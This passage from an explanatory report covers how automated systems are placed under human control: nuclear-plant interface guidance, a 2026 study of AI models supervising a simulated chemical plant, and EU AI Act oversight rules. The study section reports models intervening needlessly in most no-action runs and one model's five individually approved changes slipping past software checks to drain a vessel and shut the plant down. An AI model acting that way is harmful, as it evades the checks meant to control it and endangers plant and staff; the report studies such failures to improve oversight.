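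The guidance has no rule for choosing between the two. Its companion document lists factors to consider, including cost, operating experience and human limitations, and five levels of automation from manual to fully automatic, but it doesn't connect the factors to the levels. In 2010, O'Hara and colleagues wrote that designers had no established method for deciding which combination of automation and operator involvement was appropriate. They also warned that much of the research involved students doing fairly simple tasks on desktop computers. Ten years later, Higgins and colleagues found the NRC's guidance insufficient on which triggers to use, where to set their thresholds and how many settings to allow. *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026), the current edition, does not include the automation section in its list of updated sections.

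### An AI supervisor in a simulated chemical plant

Chemical plants have automatic controls for ordinary disturbances, and operators deal with most of the rest. Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, tested whether AI models could take over some of the operators' work in a simulated plant. The models could change targets such as pressure, turn on control systems that engineers had prepared, or run approved procedures. Instead of a person approving each action, software checked it against fixed limits and, for most actions, simulated the next six hours to see whether the action would bring the plant closer to an emergency shutdown.

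The models usually kept the plant running, but they often intervened when they should have done nothing. They did so in 40 of the 60 runs where doing nothing was the right decision. The plant kept running in all but one of those 40. In that run, a model made five changes in less than six hours. Each passed the software's check, but together they drained a vessel, and the plant shut down about seven hours after the last change.

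This is a serious problem for choosing an arrangement action by action, because each action can be acceptable even when the sequence is not. A person approving the five changes one at a time might easily have made the same mistake. The check has to cover the combined effect of recent actions, as the daily cap on currency trades does.

Alhazmi recommends a gate that blocks any intervention as long as the plant would stay within its limits without one. In a small pilot test, he added a conservative gate of this kind and measured autonomous coverage, the share of the time that the system ran the plant without handing control to an operator. Coverage fell from 1.00 to 0.408, or from 48 hours to about 20 over the study's usual 48-hour period. Using a simulation that did not include the current disturbance lowered coverage to 0.845 alone and to 0.395 when combined with the gate.

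The fall shows how much human work a cautious rule can create, and a company that bought such a system to reduce its staff would be disappointed. But a coverage of 1.00 doesn't prove that the supervision was good, since the same model had intervened in 12 of the 15 runs that needed no action in the main tests. The pilot used only four scenarios and one model, with no human operators, so it can't show whether people would have used the 28 hours well.

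The study also tested a full set of conventional controls, which kept the plant running in all 39 of their runs, never intervened needlessly, and produced about 12% more than the main AI model. For disturbances that conventional controls already handle well, it may be best to give the AI model no authority to act, even with approval.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These include many systems used in hiring, credit decisions, medical devices and critical infrastructure. The oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

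The people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

The article generally allows a system either to wait for approval or to act unless somebody stops it. But a two-second veto window would probably not count as effective oversight of a decision that takes a minute to understand, even with a prominent stop button. Approval from someone who can't interpret the output should fail for a similar reason.

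Identifying people remotely from their faces or other bodily features is a clear case of management by consent. The system's users may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. As with military targets, the second confirmation adds little if both people rely on the same poor evidence.

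Under the 2024 text, these rules were to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates may no longer apply.
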